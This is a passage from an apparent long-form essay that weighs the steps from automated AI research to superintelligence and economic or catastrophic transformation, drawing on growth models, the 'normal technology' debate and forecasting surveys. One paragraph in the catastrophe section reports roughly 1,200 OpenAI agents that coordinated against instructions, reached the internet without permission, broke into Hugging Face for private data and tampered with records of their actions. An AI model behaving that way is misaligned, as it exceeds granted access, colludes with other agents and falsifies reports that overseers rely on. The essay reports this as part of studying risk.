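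If the rates stay similar, a field that starts far behind software may reach software's current horizon within several years. A horizon one-hundredth as long needs six or seven doublings to reach that length, which would take about four years at seven months per doubling, or two years at the recent pace for software. A horizon one-thousandth as long would need about six years at the slower rate, or three at the faster one. But the nine benchmarks have clear scores, so they can't show whether the trend extends to work that is hard to score.

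Slow feedback is a further obstacle. An agent that can test a change to training code in an hour could run more than 8,000 such tests in sequence in a year, while a biologist whose experiment takes three months can run four. A laboratory can start hundreds of experiments at once, but it can't use the result of one to choose another in the same batch. Noise makes this worse, because detecting an effect half as large relative to the noise takes about four times as many observations.

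Automated AI research might solve this problem indirectly. Human scientists manage with slow feedback because they learn a lot from each result. AI researchers could work on making AI systems learn better from few examples, and they could measure success quickly in software. But nobody has yet shown that an AI system that improves at AI research also becomes good at, say, choosing experiments in biology. P(2|1) in the chain should therefore be well below 1 for a deadline of a year or two, and it can be much higher for a deadline of ten years.

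### The proportionality assumption

Chalmers's route from there to superintelligence assumes that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. If x_n is the intelligence of generation n and g is the percentage gain that each generation achieves, the series is:

x_(n+1) = x_n × (1 + g)

Under this assumption, g does not shrink. If g instead starts at 10% but is inversely proportional to intelligence, a system twice as intelligent achieves half the percentage gain, and each generation adds the same amount, 10% of the starting level. After 49 generations, intelligence is 5.9 times its starting level, compared with more than 100 times if g stays at 10%. A hundredfold gain takes 990 generations.

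That still leads to the same level of capability, but 990 generations would take more than 80 years at a month each and less than three years at a day each. The failure of proportionality would rule out superintelligence only if the gains shrank fast enough to have a finite total, and would rule out *rapid* superintelligence only if the generations also stayed long.

The assumption can't be tested in this general form, because there is no scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning, but narrower versions can. When agents trained Qwen3-4B, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of the gap they could close from 57% to 79%, so in this case a better AI system was clearly better at training AI. But results from two models can't show whether returns are rising or falling. The agents were also training models much weaker than themselves, while Chalmers's argument requires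 each system to build one stronger than itself.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers's example of Alan Turing removed one piece of support for proportionality. Thorstad also gave five general reasons to doubt that self-improvement would accelerate for long, and new evidence has affected these reasons in very different ways.

Thorstad argued in 2024 that accelerating growth rarely continues through many rounds, so people who predict it need strong evidence. At the time, they had little besides arguments and trends. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. That provides some of the evidence Thorstad asked for, but it covers only one year at one company, and his question was whether acceleration would be sustained.

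Thorstad also points out that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The standard model already includes this effect. Because estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the objection is still a serious reason for doubt, but it isn't decisive.

The argument from bottlenecks has held up best. A system's performance depends on many components, and improving most of them achieves little if one stays the same. OpenAI's agents are good at checking training runs but bad at complex inference code, and the developers whom Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied wrote far more code without releasing much more software. People who expect an explosion reply that the bottlenecks keep moving as AI learns the remaining tasks, and in Tadepalli's model this can be enough to cause one. The reply is sound,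 but it depends on how quickly AI masters the hardest tasks, which are the ones researchers measure worst.

Physical limits are a weak reason to expect AI progress to stop near the human level. Transistors are approaching the size of a few atoms, more computing requires more money and energy, and no recent result has removed these limits. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses. Better software could also bring large gains before chips became the limit, though nobody knows how large.

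Thorstad argues that huge gains in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear growth in playing strength. If intelligence behaves the same way, even very rapid growth in the resources behind it might produce unremarkable progress.

Chess also provides the best reply to this objection. Linear growth in playing strength took computers past the world champion in 1997, and they kept improving until no person had a realistic chance against them. AI has since progressed much faster in mathematics. It reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and sixteen months later it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Steady progress on some scale can therefore pass the best humans within a short time, which leaves the objection a weak argument against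 superhuman ability. It is a stronger argument against an explosion, because linear growth doesn't accelerate unless the resources behind it grow faster than exponentially.

Thorstad's case therefore gives more reason to doubt that the third step would be fast than to doubt that it would happen. The uneven abilities of today's systems support the same conclusion. A company can speed up its research with AI that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, but such a system wouldn't be superintelligent.

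Superhuman judgement will be difficult to measure. A mathematician can check a proof without being able to find it, so people can recognise superhuman mathematics. They have no such method for political judgement or the choice of a research programme. If a system had better judgement than its graders, they might mark its best answers as mistakes. A lack of measured superhuman judgement is therefore weaker evidence that systems don't have it than a lack of proofs would be for mathematical ability.

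### Experiments that would narrow the uncertainty

The most informative experiment for the first step would build on Ho and Whitfill's proposal, mentioned earlier, to give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Varying the amount of labour as well would show how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The size of the variation matters a great deal. The table shows how much total research effort would rise on fixed compute if labour and compute have equal weight, for three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between them:

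| σ | Four times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute) | 2.3 times | 35 times |

With four times the labour, the results would be so close together that ordinary differences between teams could hide the gap, but with a hundred times, even a rough measurement would separate them. No company could hire people on that scale for an experiment, but it could run one AI agent on some problems and a hundred on others. That experiment would also answer Trammell's question about how many agents can usefully work at once. It would be less informative about human researchers, because their ideas vary more than those of identical AI copies.

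A laboratory could also test Chalmers's assumption by giving every model from the past three years the same post-training problem, chip and number of hours, then plotting the quality of the result against the model's ability. A flattening curve would suggest that better AI brings shrinking gains in the ability to build AI. The researchers would need a problem without a low maximum score, because otherwise the curve would flatten as models approached that maximum.

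For general intelligence, evidence is missing on whether improvement in AI research carries over to other fields. Researchers could train one version of a model heavily on AI research and another without that training, then ask both to predict the results of unpublished experiments in biology or economics. Because the experiments would already be finished, the researchers could score the predictions immediately. If the extra training improved AI research but not the predictions, that would be direct evidence that a model can get better at AI research without getting better at general reasoning.

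Developer trials could regain some of their value by randomising whole teams for several months and counting working products instead of hours per task. Recruitment would be the main difficulty, since METR has found that some developers won't join a trial in which they might have to work without AI.

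## What economic models and history say about very large outcomes

To estimate P(4|1,2,3), a forecaster supposes that superintelligence already exists and asks how much it would change the world, and how soon. People often conflate three effects: explosive economic growth, much faster technological change, and catastrophe. Each could happen without the others. An economy could grow very quickly by adding millions of AI workers that use existing technology. Medicine could advance by decades while measured output grew at its usual rate. A virus designed with AI's help could kill millions of people even if the economy and science had otherwise barely changed.

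Explosive growth has the clearest definition. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, about ten times the normal rate. Output takes 23 years to double at 3% a year, but less than three years at 30%.

### Workers that can be copied

A country can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more adult workers, so the supply of labour limits growth. If AI could do everything workers do, the country could also use its output to add labour, in the form of chips and robots, which would then produce more output.

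Whether growth then accelerates depends on two numbers. One is r, the returns to research effort, here for technology in general. The other, d, measures how much output rises when workers and machines increase but technology stays the same. If doubling them doubles output, d is 1. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if:

r + d > 1

They use an estimate of about 0.32 for r in the US economy. Progress would fade at that value in the standard model of AI research, but that model has a fixed stock of chips. In their model, some output also goes into more machines and AI workers. If d is 1, r and d add up to 1.32, and growth would accelerate even if d were as low as 0.69.

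Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive for a time without any new technology. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If one such system could replace one worker, the economy would grow by 30% a year as long as people invested about 20% of their income, which many rich countries have done. But the result is fragile, because if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, people would have to invest all their income. Hardware prices were falling fast enough to make up for an error of that size in about eight years.

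Their $15,000 figure also excludes robots, and they mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, people would have to invest more than 80% of their income under the same formula. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on physical work.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. One objection is that governments might restrict AI, but Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers failed to keep industrial technology at home, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. Another is that building factories and power stations takes time, but China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. Explosive growth would require about 30% a year across the whole world,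 twice China's peak.

They conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. This is a much weaker claim than the one Williams describes, in which the transformation comes very shortly after superintelligence, because "this century" leaves more than seventy years.

### Weak links

Economists who doubt an explosion mostly accept this reasoning for an economy with no human tasks left, but they object that a few remaining human tasks can hold back everything else.

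Suppose that making a table takes ten hours of work, and machines can now do nine hours of that work instantly and for free. Each table still needs one hour of human work, so if all the workers move to that task, they can make ten times as many tables as before. The gain can't exceed tenfold, however much better the machines become at their share of the work.

This limit depends on two assumptions: that nothing can make up for a shortage of the remaining task, and that workers can move to it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, relax the first assumption. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, and the amount of everything else stays the same, then:

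gain in output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of model but let the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1−s). The table shows the result when 90% of tasks become free:

| σ | Workers and machines stay out of the remaining tasks | Workers and machines move to the remaining tasks |
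|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | about 215-fold | about 2,150-fold |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between labour and capital. Both are defensible readings of the economic literature, but they imply enormously different gains.

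The speed of the change matters as much as its size. A tenfold gain produces explosive growth only if it arrives within about nine years, and a hundredfold gain only if it arrives within about eighteen. Spread over forty years, a tenfold gain adds about 6% a year, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country.

Jones and Tonetti also apply their formula to particular kinds of work. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. An infinite supply of it would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they use. Making all cognitive labour infinitely productive would raise output by 18%. The 18% figure is the closest to step 4, because a superintelligent system could do almost any cognitive task. But it assumes that displaced office workers find no other work and that unlimited engineering talent never improves robots. If these workers were equally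 useful in the remaining jobs, the gain would be nearly 80%. The 18% is therefore better read as the immediate effect of unlimited cognitive labour in an otherwise unchanged economy than as a forecast.

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti let automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. They simulate two futures:

- If automation continues at its historical pace, US growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration.
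- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

One input to the calibration is weak. To measure how many tasks each industry had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool, an approach they call "heroic". Halving the tool's estimates of the automation rate greatly weakens some of their historical results.

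In the slower future, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep doing 3% of tasks forever. National accounts may therefore provide little early evidence of which path the economy is on.

Neither future begins with superintelligence. Even the faster one extrapolates from the computer industry's record, so it can't show what would happen if machines suddenly became able to do all cognitive work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a related criticism and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

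The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines can do every task. They list some tasks that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia during the night. Superintelligence would remove the intellectual obstacles to automating such work, but somebody would still have to build the robots, and patients might still want a human nurse.

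Weak links can also slow the second outcome, rapid technological change. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, research must go ten times as fast, so the stages that AI can't speed up can make up at most a tenth of the time research takes now. If testing takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project finishes only 3.3 times as fast. A superintelligent system might avoid some of this delay by choosing experiments well enough to need far fewer of them.

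### What earlier technologies did to growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts Jones's point that electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the productivity of computer users has risen by far less.

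These technologies may have contributed a lot to growth even though it held steady at 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth (here, growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain). Each wave of automation may have been needed just to keep growth going as the gains from the last one ran out, and AI could be the next such wave.

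Such gains also arrive slowly. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. They had to rearrange their buildings around production lines, hire different workers and give them more freedom before electric motors raised output much.

Over thousands of years, however, growth has not been steady. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the early agricultural era. In their preferred explanation, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop weakened when higher incomes no longer led families to have more children, and AI workers could restore it. Economists dispute how well this account fits the distant past, for which the data are poor. The historical rise does show that growth is not fixed at 2%, though the earlier accelerations took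 centuries or longer.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology*, their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes three stages, which are the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the slower change in how people and organisations work. Faster invention does not automatically speed up the other two stages.

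"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Safety also limits how fast some systems can be developed. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers spent two decades improving self-driving cars on real roads, because letting the cars learn through trial and error would have endangered people.

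Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They think superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent, so their case is partly an objection to the third step. But they argue that economic effects would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

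Scott Alexander and colleagues reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. AI companies, governments and armed forces can adopt a new system long before most hospitals do. Individuals can also bypass their institutions, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that much of doctors' AI use is mundane, such as transcribing notes, and that in 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

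A deeper part of the reply is that a superintelligent system might learn from experience faster than a person. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the twenty years that self-driving cars needed reflect how inefficiently those systems learned. The comparison with electricity has a similar weakness, because electric motors could not help anyone redesign a factory, whereas superintelligent systems could redesign it, train the staff or run a new company without the old one's habits. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that a gradual start doesn't prove that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies.

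Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that many obstacles are outside the AI system. Better software can't by itself shorten a clinical trial, repeal a law or persuade voters to accept a power line. Some of these limits protect people, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. That concession matters for P(4|1,2,3), which assumes that recursive self-improvement has already gone a long way.

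Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about economic growth in the first years after superintelligence arrives. National output depends on what hospitals, builders and farms do, so a few bold users can't raise it by 30%. The reply to them is stronger for military power and catastrophe, where one reckless organisation may be enough.

### What turns capability into catastrophe

A system could be able to do enormous harm and never do any. For catastrophe, at least one further thing has to go wrong. There are three main possibilities:

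- **Misaligned aims.** The system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down.
- **Misuse.** The system does what its user wants, and the user wants to attack a bank, a power grid or a population.
- **Concentrated power.** A government, company or small group uses the system to escape the checks that others place on it.

Any one of these could be enough, so the chain doesn't require all of them. But each needs its own evidence. Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for example, treats the difficulty of alignment as a separate premise from capability. Chan and colleagues treat loss of control and the erosion of checks on power as separate dangers of an intelligence explosion. They include biological and cyber attacks under a broader danger, that AI's abilities could grow faster than society can adapt.

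Some evidence suggests that people could lose control of AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately but instead coordinated through an improvised message board. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This shows that AI agents can escape their limits and work together against their operators' instructions, but not that they wanted lasting power or that a more capable system would keep power if it gained it.

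Weak links slow the benefits of AI but can make harm easier. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every link is essential, breaking a single one can do great damage. A bad actor might need AI that is superhuman only at hacking, which could exist well before any system can run an economy. Similarly, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver each dose of vaccine.

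Defences may improve too. Chan and colleagues expect that defence could keep up with attack in cybersecurity, where both sides can work at the speed of AI. AI could also help researchers make AI safer, and the spread of AI to many countries and companies could preserve some checks on power.

Untrustworthy AI systems can raise the risk of catastrophe and also lower the chance of explosive growth, because companies that can't trust their systems will keep people in charge of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which this leaves a quarter of all tasks to people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one-third. Automation then raises output only eightfold in total, which might not be enough for explosive growth.

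These outcomes therefore need separate estimates before anyone combines them. For example, if explosive growth has a 40% chance and catastrophe has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is between 40% and 50%, depending on how much they overlap.

### Low starting probabilities

Williams argues more generally that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Before looking at the details, a forecaster should give a low probability to the largest and fastest transformation in history, especially one predicted to happen within a few years.

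How low the probability of faster long-run growth should be depends on which past cases a forecaster uses. Jones lists about nine major innovations since the 1870s, none of which changed America's long-run growth rate. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of a first success after n failures is 1/(n+2), so the next such innovation would have a 1 in 11 chance of changing that rate. The count is debatable, since transistors and semiconductors are hardly separate cases. Adding every notable invention would make the chance far smaller. A forecaster who starts from the long-run rise in growth rates would think another acceleration much more likely.

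Evidence can then raise a low starting probability. Suppose the probability of explosive growth starts at 1 in 11, or odds of 1 to 10. Evidence that is ten times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't would make the odds even, raising the probability to 50%. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 to only about 0.1%.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a new technology deserves a low starting probability of causing explosive growth, and they would not expect it even from cheap fusion power. They think AI that could replace workers is different, because nearly all growth models allow for explosive growth once output can buy more labour but do not predict it from other inventions. This is a good reason to raise the probability for AI, but the models are not fully independent, since most assume that extra AI workers would be about as useful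 as extra people. Economists have also never been able to test the models at growth rates near 30%.

The argument from precedent is also much stronger against the whole chain than against its last step. Anyone estimating P(4|1,2,3) has already assumed that machines far more capable than any human exist, which is unprecedented. The history of electricity and computers is weak evidence about such a world, and lowering the estimate again because superintelligence is a strange idea would count the same doubt twice. A low estimate can still be right for a short deadline, because even very capable machines would need time to build the robots, factories and power stations that explosive growth requires.

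## What surveys and forecasting records show

Because models and history leave so much open, people often ask experts and practised forecasters for probabilities. Their answers are most useful when they have been right about similar questions before. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, and researchers have rarely asked how likely one step of the chain is if an earlier step has happened.

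### Who has answered questions about each step

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about the first step in the chain, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 of the interviews, the researcher gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

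The main split was between companies and universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers also discussed recursive improvement regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. One PhD student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants attributed the split both to company researchers having watched earlier doubts turn out to be wrong and to companies attracting believers and profiting from large promises. Both explanations are plausible, and interviews can't show which matters more.

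One company researcher estimated that AI would need about five more doublings to reach a 40-hour time horizon. At one doubling every four months, it would get there in spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that horizon several months early.

The best example of a conditional question comes from METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who ranked in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, or who were highly accurate on a public forecasting site. The survey defined a threefold acceleration as two years, before 2029, in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The table gives median answers:

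| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI outdoes people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year | above 18% | below 0.5% |

Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about acceleration once they supposed that AI can do long research projects, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimate. But they still disagreed about extreme events even when they supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, partly because they pictured different worlds. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant general intelligence had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. There were only 18 participants, and some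 of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians mean little.

For general intelligence, the most precisely worded forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute questioned its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in April and May 2026. The milestone is a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median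 superforecaster expects it in 2047.

People often quote these dates without the condition, which makes the forecast look earlier than it is. Multiplying by 80% gives the experts about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, and they reach even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from two questions.)

The same experts gave an average probability of 35% that AI will have had an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, well above their median of 20% for general intelligence by 2039. Comparing an average with a median may explain some of the difference. Otherwise, either these experts think very large effects can arrive before general intelligence, or their answers are inconsistent.

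### A 250-fold disagreement

The widest measured disagreement is about catastrophe. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how far apart experts are in general.

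At the start of the project, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's median was still about 170 times higher, down from 250 times. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

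The two groups nearly agree on whether general intelligence will arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of such AI gives the chance of catastrophe once it exists, which is about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics.

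The groups were divided over the third and fourth steps: when AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Much of the gap is about speed. Over the next thousand years, and counting other severe outcomes such as the loss of half the population, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Estimates also depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters both thought that AI would more likely than not cause a major harm event by 2050, which is compatible with thinking extinction very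 unlikely.

The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved, and specialists gave 24.6%.

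Superforecasters and specialists both overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount, and the specialists' was 60 times. On the questions settled so far, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In 2026, AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, and soon afterwards helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. In spring 2026, panel members expected that by the end of the year, the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would be ones that take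 people three to four hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at just over three hours.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known forecaster who expected fast progress and was largely right. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, later compared it to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. Alexander co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge. The example is also chosen in hindsight, since many people wrote about AI's future in 2021 and readers remember the one who did well.

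*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has automated research leading to superintelligence during 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on a software test by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%, but OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. An outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track by April 2026.

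The team then made the opposite error and underestimated the speed-up from AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the assessment implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

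Ryan Greenblatt's record is similar. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps with a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He then expected AI to speed up progress only slightly in 2026, but it seems to have done much more. These forecasters are among those who follow the subject most closely, so errors of a year or two in either direction look normal even for well-informed forecasts of the first step.

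### Why skill at the first step may not carry over

In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast the short-term questions accurately did not hold systematically different views on long-term risk from less accurate forecasters. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because only 38 of 172 questions had been settled. Still, it means we can't yet use short-term accuracy to choose between estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

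Even over a single year, forecasters who predicted benchmark results well misjudged AI's wider effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed forecasts from 421 volunteers. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. Volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the year's results did little to show which long-term view was right.

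The specialists had thought the Olympiad result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had. That is a good reason to trust specialists more about AI capabilities, but a much weaker reason to accept the worried group's estimate of catastrophe. The sceptics in the disagreement study gave a low estimate because of what they think would happen after powerful AI arrives. They were already 90% sure it would arrive by 2100, and being certain would have raised their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

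The forecasting error is somewhat relevant to the later steps. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which has led to poor forecasts in AI. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, there will also be more time for something to go wrong before 2100. However, their doubts about the fourth step concern physical and social obstacles, the kind that the forecasters underestimated in climate technology.

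The same caution applies to Kokotajlo. He foresaw chatbots and coding agents, which is good evidence that he understands AI progress but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent system would take over. The fourth step also requires knowledge that few AI specialists have. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) included 69 leading economists among its respondents, but economists have no past case of superintelligence to learn from either.

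### Changes of mind and holdouts in November 2026

In July 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of general intelligence by 2040. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more.

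Mathematics was a large part of the reason. AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years, although it still showed little ability to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that work and can test them, whereas mathematicians also want new concepts. His argument supports the first step well but the claim about every field less well, since many fields don't allow such quick tests.

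Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the explosive-growth model in the previous section, gave a 10–20% chance that better software on a roughly fixed stock of chips would set off an explosion within three years (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their disagreement is largely about r and computing limits, and existing data can't settle it.

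Erdil's forecast has also changed. A 2025 podcast episode with Erdil was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055. If the milestone in Erdil's current forecast is comparable to AGI, even a prominent sceptic of short timelines now expects AI to reach it about 15 years sooner.

Paul Christiano, who once led AI safety at a US government institute, is at the fast end. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The table shows how much the event and the deadline differ between forecasts that people often compare:

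| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, by November 2027 | about 33% |
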